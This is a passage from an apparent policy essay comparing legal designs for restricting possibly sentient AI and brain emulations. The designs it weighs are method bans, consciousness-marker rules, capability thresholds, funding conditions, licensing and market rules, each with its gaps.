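A ban on a method, such as brain emulation, is the easiest rule to write and explain, but it also most encourages researchers to switch methods. Officials could enforce it where teams scan brains and combine the results into a working model. It would not cover trained AI or brain organoids, and it might not cover computers with chips modelled on neurons, which some experts in the survey considered especially promising candidates for consciousness. Teams that simplified their models could also claim that the ban didn't apply to them.

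A rule covering any system with specified markers of consciousness would close that gap, because a developer could not avoid the rule by switching methods if the new system had the same markers. The rule could start from the 14 indicators that Butlin, Long and colleagues drew from neuroscientific theories of consciousness in 2023. They found no AI system with more than a few of the indicators, though they concluded that engineers could probably build most of them with existing techniques. But they assumed that the right computations are enough for consciousness. If consciousness instead requires a living body, the rule would needlessly restrict systems that are not conscious.

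Developers would also design around the markers, which would be good if they built systems that really do lack experiences, but bad if they removed the markers and left the suffering. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, recommend something similar to the first approach, "qualiaphobic" neural networks with minimal capacity for consciousness. Their main concern is that AI systems with legal rights would disempower people, and they doubt that current systems are conscious.

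Ability is easier to test than sentience, but it would be a poor marker for a rule on sentient AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, uses ability for a different purpose. It would ban systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, however developers made them. As a sentience rule, it would miss an emulated mouse, which could suffer without being able to do any of the tasks, and a company could run millions of weaker systems without reaching the threshold.

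A funding condition needs the least new law. A government can attach it to grants and apply it to funded work abroad, as American rules applied to Martin Cline's work in Israel and Italy. Universities that depend on grants would probably comply. But most respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey expected companies to lead the production of digital minds, and a company that never applies for a grant could ignore the condition. Investors could impose a similar condition on some of those companies by requiring them to follow Butlin and Lappas's principles, though a founder could look for less demanding investors.

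A licence would let a regulator decide case by case, as the British fertility authority does. The regulator could allow work on worms and flies, require evidence before a team moved on to mice, and demand reports on what happened to the systems. This would let it keep track of the research, which a government often cannot do after a ban. Licensing would not cover developers in other countries or anyone at home who ran a downloaded brain map without applying. The regulator would also need a way to judge new kinds of system, and no test for sentience is as simple as counting the days of an embryo's development, as Britain's fertility authority could.

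A market rule would stop companies from selling restricted systems, or services that depend on them, in a country or region, wherever the systems were developed. It would give foreign companies a reason to comply and reduce the incentive to relocate. It would not cover free downloads, academic research or systems that companies used only internally. It also would not stop suffering during training, before there was anything to sell. Most respondents in the survey expected only a small share of digital minds' welfare to arise before release, but some thought that intense suffering in training could outweigh everything else.

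Proving a breach of a market rule might also be difficult. A company could secretly use an emulation to produce training data for an ordinary AI system, then sell only that system. The EU's court was able to tie the cosmetics ban to the data in a product's safety report, but an AI company would have no equivalent document unless the law required it to record how it made each system.

Legislators could combine these designs, for example by requiring a licence for any system with certain markers and banning the sale of unlicensed ones. This would allow much less displacement, but it would affect the largest AI companies, which would have strong reasons to oppose it. A ban on emulation alone would meet less resistance because so few people work on it.
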